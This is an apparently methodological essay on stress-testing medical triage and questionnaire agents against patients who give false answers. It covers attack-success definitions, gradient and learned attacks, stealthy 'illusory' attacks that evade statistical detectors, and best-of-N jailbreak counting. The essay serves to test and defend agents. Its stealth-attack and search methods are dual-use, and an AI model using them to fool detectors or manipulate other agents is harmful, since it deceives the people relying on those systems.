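The best-known figures on what patients withhold from clinicians come from *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018). In 2015 the researchers surveyed 2,011 US adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 2,499 adults aged 50 or over through a web panel. They asked whether respondents had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven things. In the Mechanical Turk group, 81.1 percent said they had withheld at least one, as did 61.4 percent of the older panel.

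| Ever avoided telling a clinician that they... | Mechanical Turk | Aged 50 or over |
|---|---|---|
| disagreed with a recommendation | 45.7% | 31.4% |
| did not understand instructions | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| had an unhealthy diet | 24.5% | 20.3% |
| did not take medication as instructed | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| did not exercise | 22.2% | 21.6% |
| took a certain medication | 15.5% | 10.4% |
| took someone else's prescription medication | 13.9% | 8.8% |

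These figures do not measure how many answers in a consultation are false, because someone who withheld something once in 20 years counts the same as someone who does so at every visit. If people withhold something at 5 percent of visits, independently each time, 79 percent of them will have done it at least once after 30 visits. A lifetime figure can therefore be high even when most consultations are honest.

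The survey also measured withheld information more than false answers. A patient can avoid mentioning a medication to a doctor who never asks about it, but an agent that asks directly will get either a true answer or a false one. People most often withheld information because they didn't want to be judged or lectured, so they might be more open with a machine, but this is uncertain.

People in worse health were more likely to have withheld information, so a triage system may receive false answers most often from the patients who most need action.

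Other surveys have similar limits. In *Misrepresentation and Nonadherence Regarding COVID-19 Public Health Measures*, nearly half of 1,733 US adults reported misrepresenting their behaviour, breaking the rules or both, and the combined figure does not show how many lied. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) cites a range of 15 to 50 percent, depending on context, for clinical assessments in which patients exaggerate or invent symptoms. A tester can't set a single error rate from a range that wide, and so needs data from patients who have similar reasons to mislead.

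### Sayable, consistent and unnoticed

Testers often call a false answer "plausible" to mean that a patient could give it, that it is medically consistent, or that nobody is likely to notice it is false. These are different properties, and an answer in the five-item record can have one without another. No patient can give an answer of −0.9. A patient can report both no pain and a pain score of 7, but the two contradict each other. A 68-year-old's claim to be 40 is medically consistent, but a nurse who sees the patient would notice at once that it is false, while an online system might not.

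Patients can type medically inconsistent answers, and these reach the agent unless something in the real system catches them, such as software that queries contradictions. The test should therefore apply a consistency rule only if the real system enforces it.

Researchers have seldom examined these distinctions. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, found only 6 that explicitly considered whether an altered record kept its original meaning. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) notes that nobody had compared the proposed measures of imperceptibility with human judgement.

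Studies suggest that clinicians often miss false or misplaced information. In *Don’t blink*, 90 doctors read a radiology report containing a line that did not belong there. 75 percent noticed the line when it was a quotation from a television show, but only 21.7 percent did when it was a finding from an eye examination. Doctors also rarely detect *standardised patients*, people trained to act out a scripted illness. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, found detection rates of about 3 percent in the three reports that gave them. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study in China with ten such patients, no doctor voiced suspicion. The actors had rehearsed, and doctors may have had doubts they did not voice, but a tester should not assume that a human reader will catch a false story.

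### Detection over a whole sequence

Software can look for patterns that no single answer reveals. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, define how detectable an attack is by comparing the episodes an agent normally sees with those it sees under attack. If P is the normal probability of an episode and P′ its probability under attack, the attacker must satisfy:

average of log(P / P′) over normal episodes ≤ ε

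The quantity on the left is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. Here ε limits the difference between two sets of episodes, not how far any one answer has moved. If the divergence is zero, the agent sees exactly the same mix of episodes as usual, and no statistical test on that mix can do better than guessing.

Their smallest example has two situations, a rare one that occurs one-third of the time and a common one that occurs two-thirds of the time. The agent sees which one it is in and chooses an action, earning 1 on average. An attacker who always shows it the wrong situation cuts this to 0, but the agent then sees the rare situation two-thirds of the time. Seeing the rare situation in 20 of 30 episodes is 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely under the attack as without it.

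To stay hidden, the attacker always lies when the true situation is the rare one and lies half the time when it is the common one. The agent then sees the rare situation in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of episodes, the same share as without an attack. Hiding the attack makes it less damaging, because the agent's average reward falls to 1/6 instead of 0.

In a clinic, this describes an intruder who alters many records. Making every urgent patient look routine would cause a suspicious drop in urgent cases. The intruder could hide the drop by making some routine patients look urgent. A patient who lies in one consultation doesn't need to do this, because one ordinary-looking episode does not noticeably change the overall mix of urgent and routine cases.

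Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested learned attacks on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole. A detector set to wrongly flag 3 percent of normal episodes caught nearly all the older attacks but very few of the illusory ones. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks were about as likely to accept the illusory attacks as they were to accept normal footage. The group was small and the simulations were simple, so the result is only weak evidence about clinicians. The false-alarm rate would also be demanding in practice, since 3 percent of 300 requests a day would mean flagging nine honest patients.

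A longer record gives a detector more data. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its method reliably detects even intermittent attacks, and analyses how much learning time detection takes. A questionnaire gives a detector little time to learn within one consultation. Liu's version of the mortality agent asked an average of 4.2 questions.

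Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of stealth. An observation is *history-aligned* if it could follow from what the agent has already observed, and *trajectory-faithful* if the recent observations stay close to the truth. One version of their attack removes a pedestrian from a car's camera view and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. Another shows a consistent but false journey in which the car has already passed the crossing. The medical equivalents are a patient who hides one symptom and a patient who invents a coherent illness. Software that has only the patient's answers may not detect the invented illness.

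### Too narrow or too wide

If the permitted set of false answers is too wide, every useful system fails the test. An urgent patient who can give any answer to every question can produce exactly the same record as a routine patient, and no agent can tell them apart. The only sure defence is to ignore every answer that someone could fake. Kireev and colleagues built models that did this and compared them with ordinary models. Accuracy barely changed for detecting automated Twitter accounts (0.773 against 0.775), but it fell from 0.755 to 0.685 for payment fraud and from 0.680 to 0.556 for home loans, where guessing scores about 0.5. With this defence, the mortality agent could use only the three items it starts with (age, sex and race).

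Reporting results for a series of widening sets of false answers is therefore more informative. The first set might allow one false answer that is easy to give, the next two such answers, and the next any two false answers. Two agents can be compared only on the same set. An agent that fails after one easy lie has a more urgent problem than one that fails only when the patient invents an entire medical history.

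A test that allows too few false answers misses real attacks. In the triage example, the ten patients in group A have all three symptoms, and the only single false answer that gets them rated "routine" is denying that the pain spreads to the arm. This lie produces "yes" followed by "no", the record that no honest patient in the sample of 100 gives. A rarity limit based on that sample would forbid the lie and make all ten patients look safe from it. Yet pain at rest that stays in the chest is medically ordinary, and the triage agent does not check for it. The example should therefore keep its existing plausibility limit, which allows any "yes" or "no".

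## What counts as a successful attack over a sequence of questions

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve a stated effect, so it can be interpreted only if the tester names the effect and says which attempts are in the total. Suppose a patient gives the triage agent one false answer, and the agent asks a different second question but reaches the same decision as it would have with a true answer. One tester might record this as a successful attack and another as a failed one.

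### Four levels of success

The tester runs the agent twice on the same patient, once with honest answers and once with a false answer. The honest run has questions q₁ to qₙ and decision d, and the attacked run has questions q′₁ to q′ₘ and decision d′. In the table, π is the policy.

| Level | The attack succeeds if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Action | π(s′) ≠ π(s) | The agent's next action changes when one false answer turns record s into s′ |
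| Path | (q′₁, …, q′ₘ) ≠ (q₁, …, qₙ) | The agent asks different questions, or the same ones in a different order |
| Decision | d′ ≠ d | The final advice changes |
| Outcome | J′ < J, or H′ > H | The total reward J falls, or the harm to patients H rises |

A changed action is the easiest effect to measure, because the tester can alter one answer in a stored record and see what the agent would do next without playing out the consultation. This is a good way to find the points where an agent is most sensitive. *WMAttack* (2026), a method for testing agents that use a learned model of their surroundings, computes the share of decision points at which a false observation changes the action. For actions on a continuous scale, such as doses, it counts only changes above a threshold.

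Many changed actions are harmless, so counting changed actions can exaggerate the danger. Sun and colleagues guided their attack by the Q-value, in the true situation, of the action the agent chooses after a false observation. This value is more informative because it does not fall when the agent switches to an equally good action. A stricter count includes only cases where the agent takes the action the attacker wanted. Bissey and colleagues built attacks against two agents trained with the same algorithm and tested each attack on the agent it was built for. One agent took the intended action 45.8 percent of the time and the other 2.3 percent.

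A change in the sequence of questions shows that a lie has influenced the consultation. But the sequence also changes if the agent only swaps two questions, and it stays the same if the patient lies in answer to the last one. It helps to count the questions from the honest run that the agent no longer asks, because the lie has kept the true answers to them out of the record.

For the mortality questionnaire, Liu counted an attack as successful if it changed the final prediction, which is what the patient or doctor sees. This measure does not distinguish a missed case from a false alarm, and it leaves out harm done along the way, such as an unnecessary invasive test before a correct diagnosis.

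The outcome is closest to what matters, and the hardest to measure. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, studied attackers who falsify what the agent sees but leave the true state alone. In their notation, slightly simplified, the lost reward is:

V(s) − min V_ν(s), where the minimum is over all permitted attackers ν

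V(s) is the agent's expected total reward from true state s when its observations are correct, and V_ν(s) is its expected total reward from s when attacker ν chooses those observations.

Lost reward is a good measure of an attack's harm only if the reward reflects how well the patient is served. The Shaham agent, for example, earns about 0.05 for every question it asks. Suppose that, with truthful answers, the agent asks two questions and the guesser then assigns the true outcome a probability of 0.80, for a total reward of 0.90 before discounting. If a false answer leads the agent to ask six questions and lowers the probability to 0.65, the total rises to 0.95. Measured by lost reward, the attack has helped the agent, even though the patient has answered four more questions and received a worse prediction.

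*WMAttack* divides the lost reward by 1 plus the size of the clean reward. This avoids division by zero but makes the score depend on the reward's scale. Halving a clean reward of 90 scores 0.49, but halving one of 0.9 scores 0.24.

Averages can also hide rare disasters. An attack that lowers every patient's score by 1 point has the same average effect as one that lowers a single patient's score in every 100 by 100 points. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) therefore gives guaranteed minimums for a risk-sensitive measure instead of the average. Training agents to avoid risk raised these minimums at first, but overly cautious agents did worse.

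It would save a great deal of work if stable actions guaranteed good outcomes. Zhang and colleagues proved a link of this kind:

lost reward ≤ α × D, with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × (largest single reward)

D is the largest shift in the agent's action probabilities that any permitted false observation can cause, from 0 for no shift to 1 for a complete one, and γ is the discount factor. With the Shaham agent's discount factor of 0.95 and a largest reward of 1, α is 762. An agent that earns between 0 and 1 per step has an expected total reward of at most 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.026. For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, D is 1 if even one false answer changes one action. The tester therefore has to measure actions and outcomes separately. *CROP* (2021), a method for proving limits on the damage an attack can do, likewise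 gives one guarantee for each action and another for the total reward.

### One false answer to the first question

Now suppose that all 100 patients of the triage agent answer Q1 (pain at rest) falsely and everything else truthfully.

| Group | Patients | What the agent hears | Honest decision | New decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | Q1 no, Q3 yes | urgent | urgent | no change |
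| B | 10 | Q1 no, Q3 no | urgent | routine | missed case |
| C | 10 | Q1 yes, Q2 no | urgent | routine | missed case |
| D | 60 | Q1 yes, Q2 no | routine | routine | no change |
| E | 10 | Q1 yes, Q2 yes | routine | urgent | false alarm |

The second question changes for 100 of 100 patients, and the decision changes for 30 of 100 (groups B, C and E). The agent misses 20 of the 30 urgent patients and raises false alarms for 10 of the 70 others. The attack's success rate can therefore correctly be reported as 100, 30, 67 or 14 percent, depending on which of these outcomes counts as success.

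A patient in group B has pain at rest that spreads to the arm, and is not breathless. The patient denies having pain at rest. The agent then asks about breathlessness, and the patient says no. Only the first answer is false, but the agent misses the case because it never asks about the arm.

A tester who edits finished records would not find this. In an *attack on a finished record*, the tester changes an answer after the agent has chosen its questions. Group B's record would change from "Q1 yes, Q2 yes" to "Q1 no, Q2 yes", but the decision would still be "urgent" because the agent decides by the second answer alone. Editing Q1 in all 100 finished records changes no decisions, while giving the same false answer *during the consultation* changes 30.

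### One false answer anywhere

The threat model lets patients choose which answer to falsify. Each of the 100 patients can change the agent's decision with one false answer, to the second question, so the attack success rate is 100 percent. That rate is not very informative about this particular agent, as a comparison with two other invented agents shows. Both classify all 100 honest patients correctly.

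The *reordered agent* asks Q2 first, then Q1 if the answer is "yes" or Q3 if it is "no". It decides "urgent" if the second answer is "yes". The *checklist* always asks Q1 and then Q3, and decides "urgent" if either answer is "yes".

| | Triage agent | Reordered agent | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False first answer** | | | |
| Second question changes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Decision changes | 30 | 20 | 80 |
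| Missed cases, out of 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms, out of 70 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| **One false answer anywhere** | | | |
| Decisions changed if each patient picks the best step to lie | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Decisions changed on average if the step is random | 65 | 60 | 80 |

If patients can lie at either step, the triage agent and the reordered agent both score 100 on the test, even though a false first answer causes ten false alarms with the triage agent and none with the reordered agent.

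The attack budget is too large for such a short questionnaire, because one false answer is half of the answers the agent receives. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in training, where false observations compound over an episode. If they are too strong, the task becomes impossible and the agent learns nothing. Reporting results separately for each step restores detail that the overall result omits.

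The last two rows rank the agents differently. The checklist is the most robust of the three when patients choose the best moment to lie, because group A's two true symptoms protect it from a single lie. It is the least robust when the lie comes at a random point. The path measure doesn't settle the ranking either, because it shows no effect on the checklist from a false first answer that changes 80 decisions.

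### Which patients, which attempts, which comparison

Liu tested attacks on 1,000 cases that the agent had first classified correctly. This is reasonable if success means turning a right answer into a wrong one, but readers can easily mistake the resulting rate for a share of all patients. Liu's agent was right 89 percent of the time without an attack. If an attack made half of the agent's correct predictions wrong, the success rate would be 50 percent, but 44.5 percent of all patients would have newly wrong predictions. The agent's overall error rate would rise from 11 percent to up to 55.5 percent.

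This denominator also complicates comparisons between two agents, because each agent classifies a different set of patients correctly. An agent that is right only about the easy cases may look robust. The tester can compare the two on patients whom both classify correctly, and also report each agent's performance on clean inputs.

Testers also have to decide whether to count lies that patients never get to tell. Suppose a tester plans a false answer to Q2, which the agent asks only groups A and B. The lie changes the decision for all 20 patients who tell it, so the attack succeeds for 100 percent of the patients asked and 20 percent of all 100 patients. The first rate measures how much the answer matters once the agent asks for it, and the second measures the risk across the clinic.

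Attack success should be calculated separately for each direction of error, with one rate among correctly classified people who died and another among correctly classified people who survived. Liu reported one success rate for both directions. Only 4.5 percent of the people in Liu's data died within four years, so people who died can make up at most about 5 percent of the correctly classified cases. An attack that made the agent miss all of those deaths would add only about five percentage points to the combined rate.

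A successful attack must also change the decision in the direction the attacker wants. In the triage example, a false first answer gets 10 of the 70 non-urgent patients seen sooner. It would also let 20 of the 30 urgent patients avoid admission, but 10 of those (group C) would have to claim a symptom they don't have, which is implausible for patients who want to go home.

The attack budget should include the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined tests of *jailbreaks*, which are tricks for getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. In one published comparison, a new method succeeded on 89 percent of requests and an older one on 31 percent. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising, while the older one generated only one. If a request has a 1 percent chance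 of working each time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent requests without a jailbreak to one of the safer models, 50 times each, at a setting that made its responses highly random. For 83 percent of the requests, at least one response complied.

The same arithmetic applies to a patient who can restart an online consultation. If the agent's behaviour is partly random and a lie works 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent tries succeeds is 41 percent. The tester should report the success rate for one try and for the number of tries the real system allows.

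If the agent makes random choices, two honest runs may differ. Using the same random seed (the number that starts the random choices) for the honest and attacked runs reduces this variation but may not remove it, because the runs can use random numbers differently after the first changed question. The tester should repeat both runs with several seeds and measure how often two honest runs disagree. Comparing the attack with the same number of random false answers shows how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choice of false answers.

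Successful attacks are harder to count when the agent can stop early. A lie may make the agent stop after three questions, before a second lie planned for question five. The tester should treat stopping as an action and keep the run in the total, since dropping it would exclude the patients whose consultations the first lie cut short. A lie can also make the consultation longer. Extra questions and tests take time, and the tests may be invasive, so the tester should report how many the attack adds, even if the final advice is right.

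### Playing out the rest of the episode

Bissey and colleagues at the US research organisation MITRE measured attacks by their effects at the end of an episode. In their framework, the tester chooses in advance which *properties* of a finished episode to compare. In their cybersecurity game, these included the agent's win rate, the number of machines each side had left, and the length of the game. The software plays the game to the end only if a false observation changes the agent's action, and then compares the final properties with those of an unattacked game.

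Since games can vary by chance, the framework allows repeated runs of both kinds. It compares every attacked run with every unattacked one and averages the results:

impact = average of D(p′, p) over all pairs of runs

Here p′ is the value of a property after an attacked run, and p is its value after an unattacked one. The tester can define D as the difference p′ − p, which shows whether the attack helped or hurt, or as 1 if the values differ and 0 if they match.

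The simpler version can give an impact above 0 even when the attack has no effect. If the agent wins half its games with or without the attack, the average difference is correctly 0. But half of all pairs consist of one win and one loss, so the simpler version gives an impact of 0.5. Comparing pairs of unattacked runs in the same way would also give about 0.5, showing that the attack had no effect.

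The most damaging item to falsify in the game was whether one particular machine guarded another. The early attacks that tended to backfire falsified this item and left fewer of the network's machines standing. They had all changed the agent's action, so a test that checked only the action would have counted them as successes.

The framework continues the game after an attack only if the false value changes the agent's action. This rule suits that game because the false value lasts for one step, after which the agent sees the true network again. In a questionnaire, the false answer stays in the record, so it can change the final decision even if it doesn't change which question is asked next. The checklist asks Q3 whatever the patient answers to Q1, so the rule would discard every false answer to Q1, including the 80 that change the decision.

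### False evidence or faulty reasoning

Counting changed decisions as successful attacks assumes that the agent should have reached the same decision despite the false input. That is reasonable for an image with a few altered specks. But if a patient falsely denies chest pain, a competent doctor might also reach a different conclusion. Similarly, when the driving attack by Sun and colleagues removes a pedestrian from the camera view, driving on is the correct response to the altered image.

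*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) describes three definitions of a successful attack found in the literature. Here f(x) is the model's output for the original input x, c(x) is the correct output, and x′ is the altered input.

- *Prediction change*: f(x′) ≠ f(x). The output differs from what it was before.
- *Corrupted instance*: f(x′) ≠ c(x). The output is wrong for the original input.
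- *Error region*: f(x′) ≠ c(x′). The output is wrong for the altered input.

The three definitions agree if the model was right to begin with and the change is too small to alter the correct output. Otherwise they can give very different results. Suppose a disease is present exactly when a patient has two particular symptoms, but a model flags it only if the patient has those two and eight irrelevant ones. If every answer is equally likely to be yes or no, it takes about five changed answers on average to change the model's output, but only about one to reach a record that the model gets wrong. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition, under which a perfect model can never fail, whereas it can look highly vulnerable under the other two.

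Medicine makes a similar distinction for human doctors. In *Framing diagnostic error*, Hunter, Singareddy and Mundt (2024) write that an error can mean a departure from the truth, or from what a doctor could reasonably or expertly have concluded from the information available. Researchers classify errors caused by misleading information from patients as "no-fault" (*The development and validation of the clinicians’ awareness towards cognitive errors (CATChES)*).

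Testers can score the agent against the patient's true condition. This measures what happens to patients, and the data, such as death records, are often available. But it can count unavoidable errors against the agent. If a patient in group B denies having pain at rest, their answers to all three questions are the same as an honest group E patient's, so no agent limited to these questions can get both right. For agents that choose what information to collect, *Towards Robust Active Feature Acquisition* (2021) called it an open question whether an adversarially robust version exists.

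Another way is to score the agent against an expert who receives the same record. Suppose the expert sends patients to urgent care if they report pain at rest or breathlessness, a rule that is right for all 100 honest patients. The table compares the expert with the triage agent after a false answer to Q1.

| Group | Patients | True need | Agent | Expert | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | urgent | urgent | urgent | no error |
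| B | 10 | urgent | routine | routine | false evidence |
| C | 10 | urgent | routine | urgent | faulty reasoning |
| D | 60 | routine | routine | urgent | faulty reasoning, right by luck |
| E | 10 | routine | urgent | urgent | false evidence |

The agent gets 30 patients wrong when judged against their true condition (groups B, C and E) and 70 when judged against the expert's opinion (groups C and D). Only group C is in both counts. The records for groups C and D both show pain at rest that does not spread to the arm, a combination that no honest patient in the sample reports. Bissey and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their game, where attacks were more likely to succeed in situations that the agent had probably rarely encountered in training.

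A developer could correct the agent's reasoning by making every "yes" to Q1 lead to "urgent". The agent would then agree with the expert on every record, just as the checklist does. But the false first answer would change 80 decisions instead of 30. Missed cases would fall from 20 to 10, while false alarms would rise from 10 to 70. An agent that reasons better from its evidence can therefore be easier to manipulate. A developer who looked only at the share of changed decisions would reject the correction.

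Expert scoring is expensive. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that testers usually have no correct labels for altered inputs, so somebody has to judge each false record afresh. Errors in those judgements can distort comparisons between agents. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which the true attack success rate is 50 percent on each of two systems, and a judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The measured success rates average 60 and 46 percent because the judge makes different kinds of error on each system.

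An expert who sees only the agent's record also can't fault its choice of questions. An agent that asks two useless questions and decides "routine" might agree with an expert who has seen only those two answers. A fairer test would let the expert question the patient, while the patient keeps telling the same lie. That test fits one of the definitions of error that Hunter and colleagues list, a missed opportunity, where something done differently could have led to the correct diagnosis earlier.

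A tester can also give credit for seeking confirmation. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for health agents that talk to patients, reserves a higher score for agents that check the patient's risk factors and ask about important gaps before giving guidance. It does not penalise an agent for skipping these checks in a clear emergency, because the priority then is getting the patient to care. Outside emergencies, it does not require the agent to verify information already in the patient's profile if no gap would change the advice. This is sensible when records are accurate, but an agent could earn full credit while relying on a false entry.

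Credit for confirmation rewards the agent for checking an answer, whether or not the check uncovers a lie. The attack budget can also make confirmation look more effective than it is. If the triage agent asked Q1 twice and the budget allowed one false answer, the patient would have to tell the truth the other time, and the agent would always catch the contradiction. A real patient who wants to go home will say "no" again. The test should let patients repeat a lie without counting it against the budget again.

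## Searching for the worst case across a whole consultation

After deciding what counts as success, a tester has to find the false answers that achieve it. A weak search can make a vulnerable agent look safe. For example, a tester who only edited Q1 in the triage agent's finished records would find no changed decisions, although every patient can change the decision by lying once during the consultation.

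### Following the gradient

Many white-box attacks follow the gradient. The *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the true input, y is the correct output, J measures the model's error, and ∇J is the gradient, a list of slopes, one for each input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every input moves by the full ε in whichever direction increases the error. If the slopes for three inputs are 0.8, −0.1 and 0.02 and ε is 0.1, FGSM raises the first and third inputs by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1.

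*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

xₙ₊₁ = project[xₙ + δ · sign(∇J(xₙ, y))]

The step size is δ, and "project" means moving to the nearest permitted input whenever a step leaves the permitted set. PGD often starts from a slightly randomised input, and a tester can repeat it from several starting points in case one fails to produce a successful attack. When the target is an agent, y is usually the action the agent would take without the attack, so the attack pushes the agent towards a different action.

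The extra steps can make an attack much more damaging. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a simulated four-legged robot with several methods, all under the same limit. Random noise cut its average reward by only 1.5 percent, so a tester who had tried nothing else would have thought the robot was safe. FGSM cut the reward by 13.0 percent. A repeated version of FGSM, which also varied the input at random before calculating each gradient, cut it by 23.7 percent with 10 steps and 28.4 percent with 20.

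### What goes wrong with a finished record

FGSM and PGD alter a fixed input, so applying them to a finished record can produce one that could never occur in a consultation. For a patient in group B of the triage example, changing Q1 to "no" and keeping the Q2 answer gives "Q1 no, Q2 yes". The triage agent can never collect this record, because after a "no" to Q1 it asks Q3. The tester therefore can't learn anything about a real consultation from the agent's decision on this record.

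The same shortcut can produce attacks that no patient could carry out. For each question, the Shaham agent's state records the answer and whether the question was asked, and a gradient attack can change any of these numbers. It might fill in the answer to a question the agent never asked, or mark an unasked question as asked.

Calculating the gradient through the whole consultation doesn't fix this, because the agent's choice of question changes abruptly. Suppose asking Q2 has a Q-value of 0.90 and asking Q3 has one of 0.85. A small change that lowers the first value to 0.88 doesn't affect the choice, so the slope is zero. A slightly larger change makes the agent switch to Q3, and the patient's answer to Q3 doesn't come from a differentiable formula. *CIVA* (2026), which describes an attack on agents that work from images, deals with a similar obstacle by using quantities inside the agent,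 such as its estimate of future reward, as a stand-in for the real reward. For a questionnaire, gradients can help shortlist promising lies, but the tester should then rerun the consultation with each lie and count only the results of the reruns.

Since many changed actions are harmless, an attack's effect also depends on where it concentrates its perturbations. In another 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The robot still reached the goal when the attack spread its perturbations evenly over everything the robot sensed, but it ran into hazards and failed when an attack of the same total size concentrated on what lay in front of the robot.

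### Treating the attacker as a second agent

An attacker who wants to do the most damage over a whole episode has to plan ahead, and reinforcement learning is designed for that kind of planning. Zhang and colleagues formalised the problem in 2020 as a *state-adversarial decision process*. At each step, the attacker shows the agent a false state ν(s) in place of the true state s, chosen from a permitted set B(s). The agent then draws its action from π(a | ν(s)). The next state depends on that action and on the true state s, which the attacker does not change.

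If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker's actions are the false states, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and the agent is simply part of the attacker's environment. The agent's expected total reward under the best possible attack satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

V(s) = the minimum, over every ŝ in B(s), of the average of r + γV(s′)

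The average is over the actions the agent might take on seeing ŝ and the true states s′ that might follow. Zhang and colleagues proved that repeatedly applying this equation leads to the true worst case. If the attacker has a budget for the whole episode, the state must also include the number of lies left. For a questionnaire, the state must also include the record so far, because a false answer stays in it.

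The triage agent shows why planning ahead matters. A patient in group A has all three symptoms, wants to go home and can tell one lie. Working backwards from the second question:

- If the patient admits to pain at rest, the agent asks Q2. The patient still has a lie left, says "no", and goes home.
- If the patient denies pain at rest, the agent asks Q3. The patient has no lies left, admits to being breathless, and the decision is "urgent".

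The patient should therefore tell the truth first. A search that always uses the lie at the first opportunity would wrongly classify all ten patients in group A as safe.

The defender's problem is harder because, as Zhang and colleagues showed, there may be no policy that does best in every state when the attacker responds to it. They also showed that acting at random can beat any predictable policy. In their three-state example, the best ordinary policy earned no reward under attack, while a random policy was unaffected because its actions did not depend on its observations.

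### Learned and timed attacks

Large problems have too many states for the equation to be solved exactly. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead trained a second neural network as the attacker. Training it requires only running the agent many times and observing how much reward it earns, without access to the agent's gradients or parameters.

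The learned attacker was tested on simulated robots, including a four-legged one called Ant. Ant earned a reward of 5,687 without an attack and 5,261 with random noise. The strongest earlier attack reduced this to 268, and the robot more or less stopped moving. The learned attacker reduced it to −872 by making the robot go backwards. A version of Ant with robust training earned 3,412 under the earlier attack but only 2,511 under the learned one, so testing with the earlier attack alone had made the defence look better than it was.

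Agents without a neural network, such as the triage agent, can also be vulnerable. In a small grid world, the same researchers calculated an agent's best policy exactly, without a network. An attacker who could misreport the agent's position by one square still drove it into a trap repeatedly.

Earlier research had focused on when to attack. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote the problem as:

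minimise the expected total reward, subject to b₁ + b₂ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

Each b is 1 if the attacker interferes at that step and 0 if not, L is the length of the episode, and Γ is the attack budget. There are 2ᴸ possible timings, not counting the choice of false input. *Sharpening the Spear* (2025), a study of attacks on driving agents, poses a similar problem and notes that it quickly gets harder as episodes get longer.

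Lin and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb, attacking only when the agent strongly preferred one action to another. They measured this preference by the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions. In the video game Pong, the gap is large when the ball is about to reach the paddle and small when it is far away. Across five games, this method did as much damage as attacking at every step, with about a quarter as many attacks.

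They also tried to steer agents to a particular state. Their program predicted the results of 2,000 possible sequences of actions, kept the 400 that ended closest to the target, and used those to generate better ones. It then showed the agent a false image so that the agent would take the first action in the plan, and planned again. This worked more than 70 percent of the time. An attacker who wants the system to recommend a particular drug, not just make any wrong decision, would need a search of this kind.

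The rule about timing is less reliable for questionnaires because a lie can change the final decision without changing the next question. Changing an action can also backfire, as it did in Bissey and colleagues' network game.

### How much searching is enough?

Whether a learned attacker finds a weakness can depend on its own settings, such as its learning rate. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran the same 432 versions of a learned attacker against agents trained with six different defences. The sets of the strongest 5 percent of versions against each defence overlapped little. A tester who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses it on another is therefore likely to overestimate the second agent's robustness.

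Their main tests used 2,328 attackers of three types against each agent, compared with between 30 and about 200 in most earlier work. The results for one simulated walking robot show why it helps to use several types. Without an attack, the robot earned a reward of 5,781. The strongest attacker of each type reduced this to 4,701, 3,737 and 1,624. A tester who used only the first type would have reported a loss of 19 percent, when the true loss was at least 72 percent.

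Averaging over attackers can also mislead. One agent had the best average result but failed catastrophically against a few attackers, while another had a lower average and no such failures. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result, or the average over the worst few percent of attackers.

Thorough searches take a lot of computing time. Testing six training methods on one simulated robot took about 8,292 processor-hours, not counting the earlier tests used to choose the agents. To save time, the researchers also tried random samples of 7 to 56 of an attacker's settings. None produced a stronger attack than the full search, though the larger samples came closer.

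### Trying every lie

Questionnaires are often short enough to test every allowed pattern of false answers, which makes all this unnecessary. Suppose an agent asks eight yes/no questions and the attack budget allows up to two false answers. The patient can give no false answers (1 pattern), one (8 patterns) or two (28 patterns), for a total of 37. The tester reruns the complete consultation for each pattern, letting the agent choose its questions afresh. For 1,000 patients, that is 37,000 short runs.

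The number of patterns depends on how many questions the agent asks, not on how many it can choose from. A pattern such as "lie at the third and sixth questions" applies whichever questions the agent asks at those points. Testing an agent that picks eight questions from a list of 50 therefore still takes only 37 runs per patient, provided that the agent always asks the same question when it has the same record.

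| Yes/no questions asked | At most 1 lie | At most 2 lies | At most 3 lies | Any number of lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 37 | 93 | 256 |
| 20 | 21 | 211 | 1,351 | 1,048,576 |
| 50 | 51 | 1,276 | 20,876 | about 10¹⁵ |

Questions with more options need more runs. If each of the eight questions has five possible answers, each allows four different lies, and allowing up to two lies per consultation gives 1 + 32 + 448 = 481 patterns.

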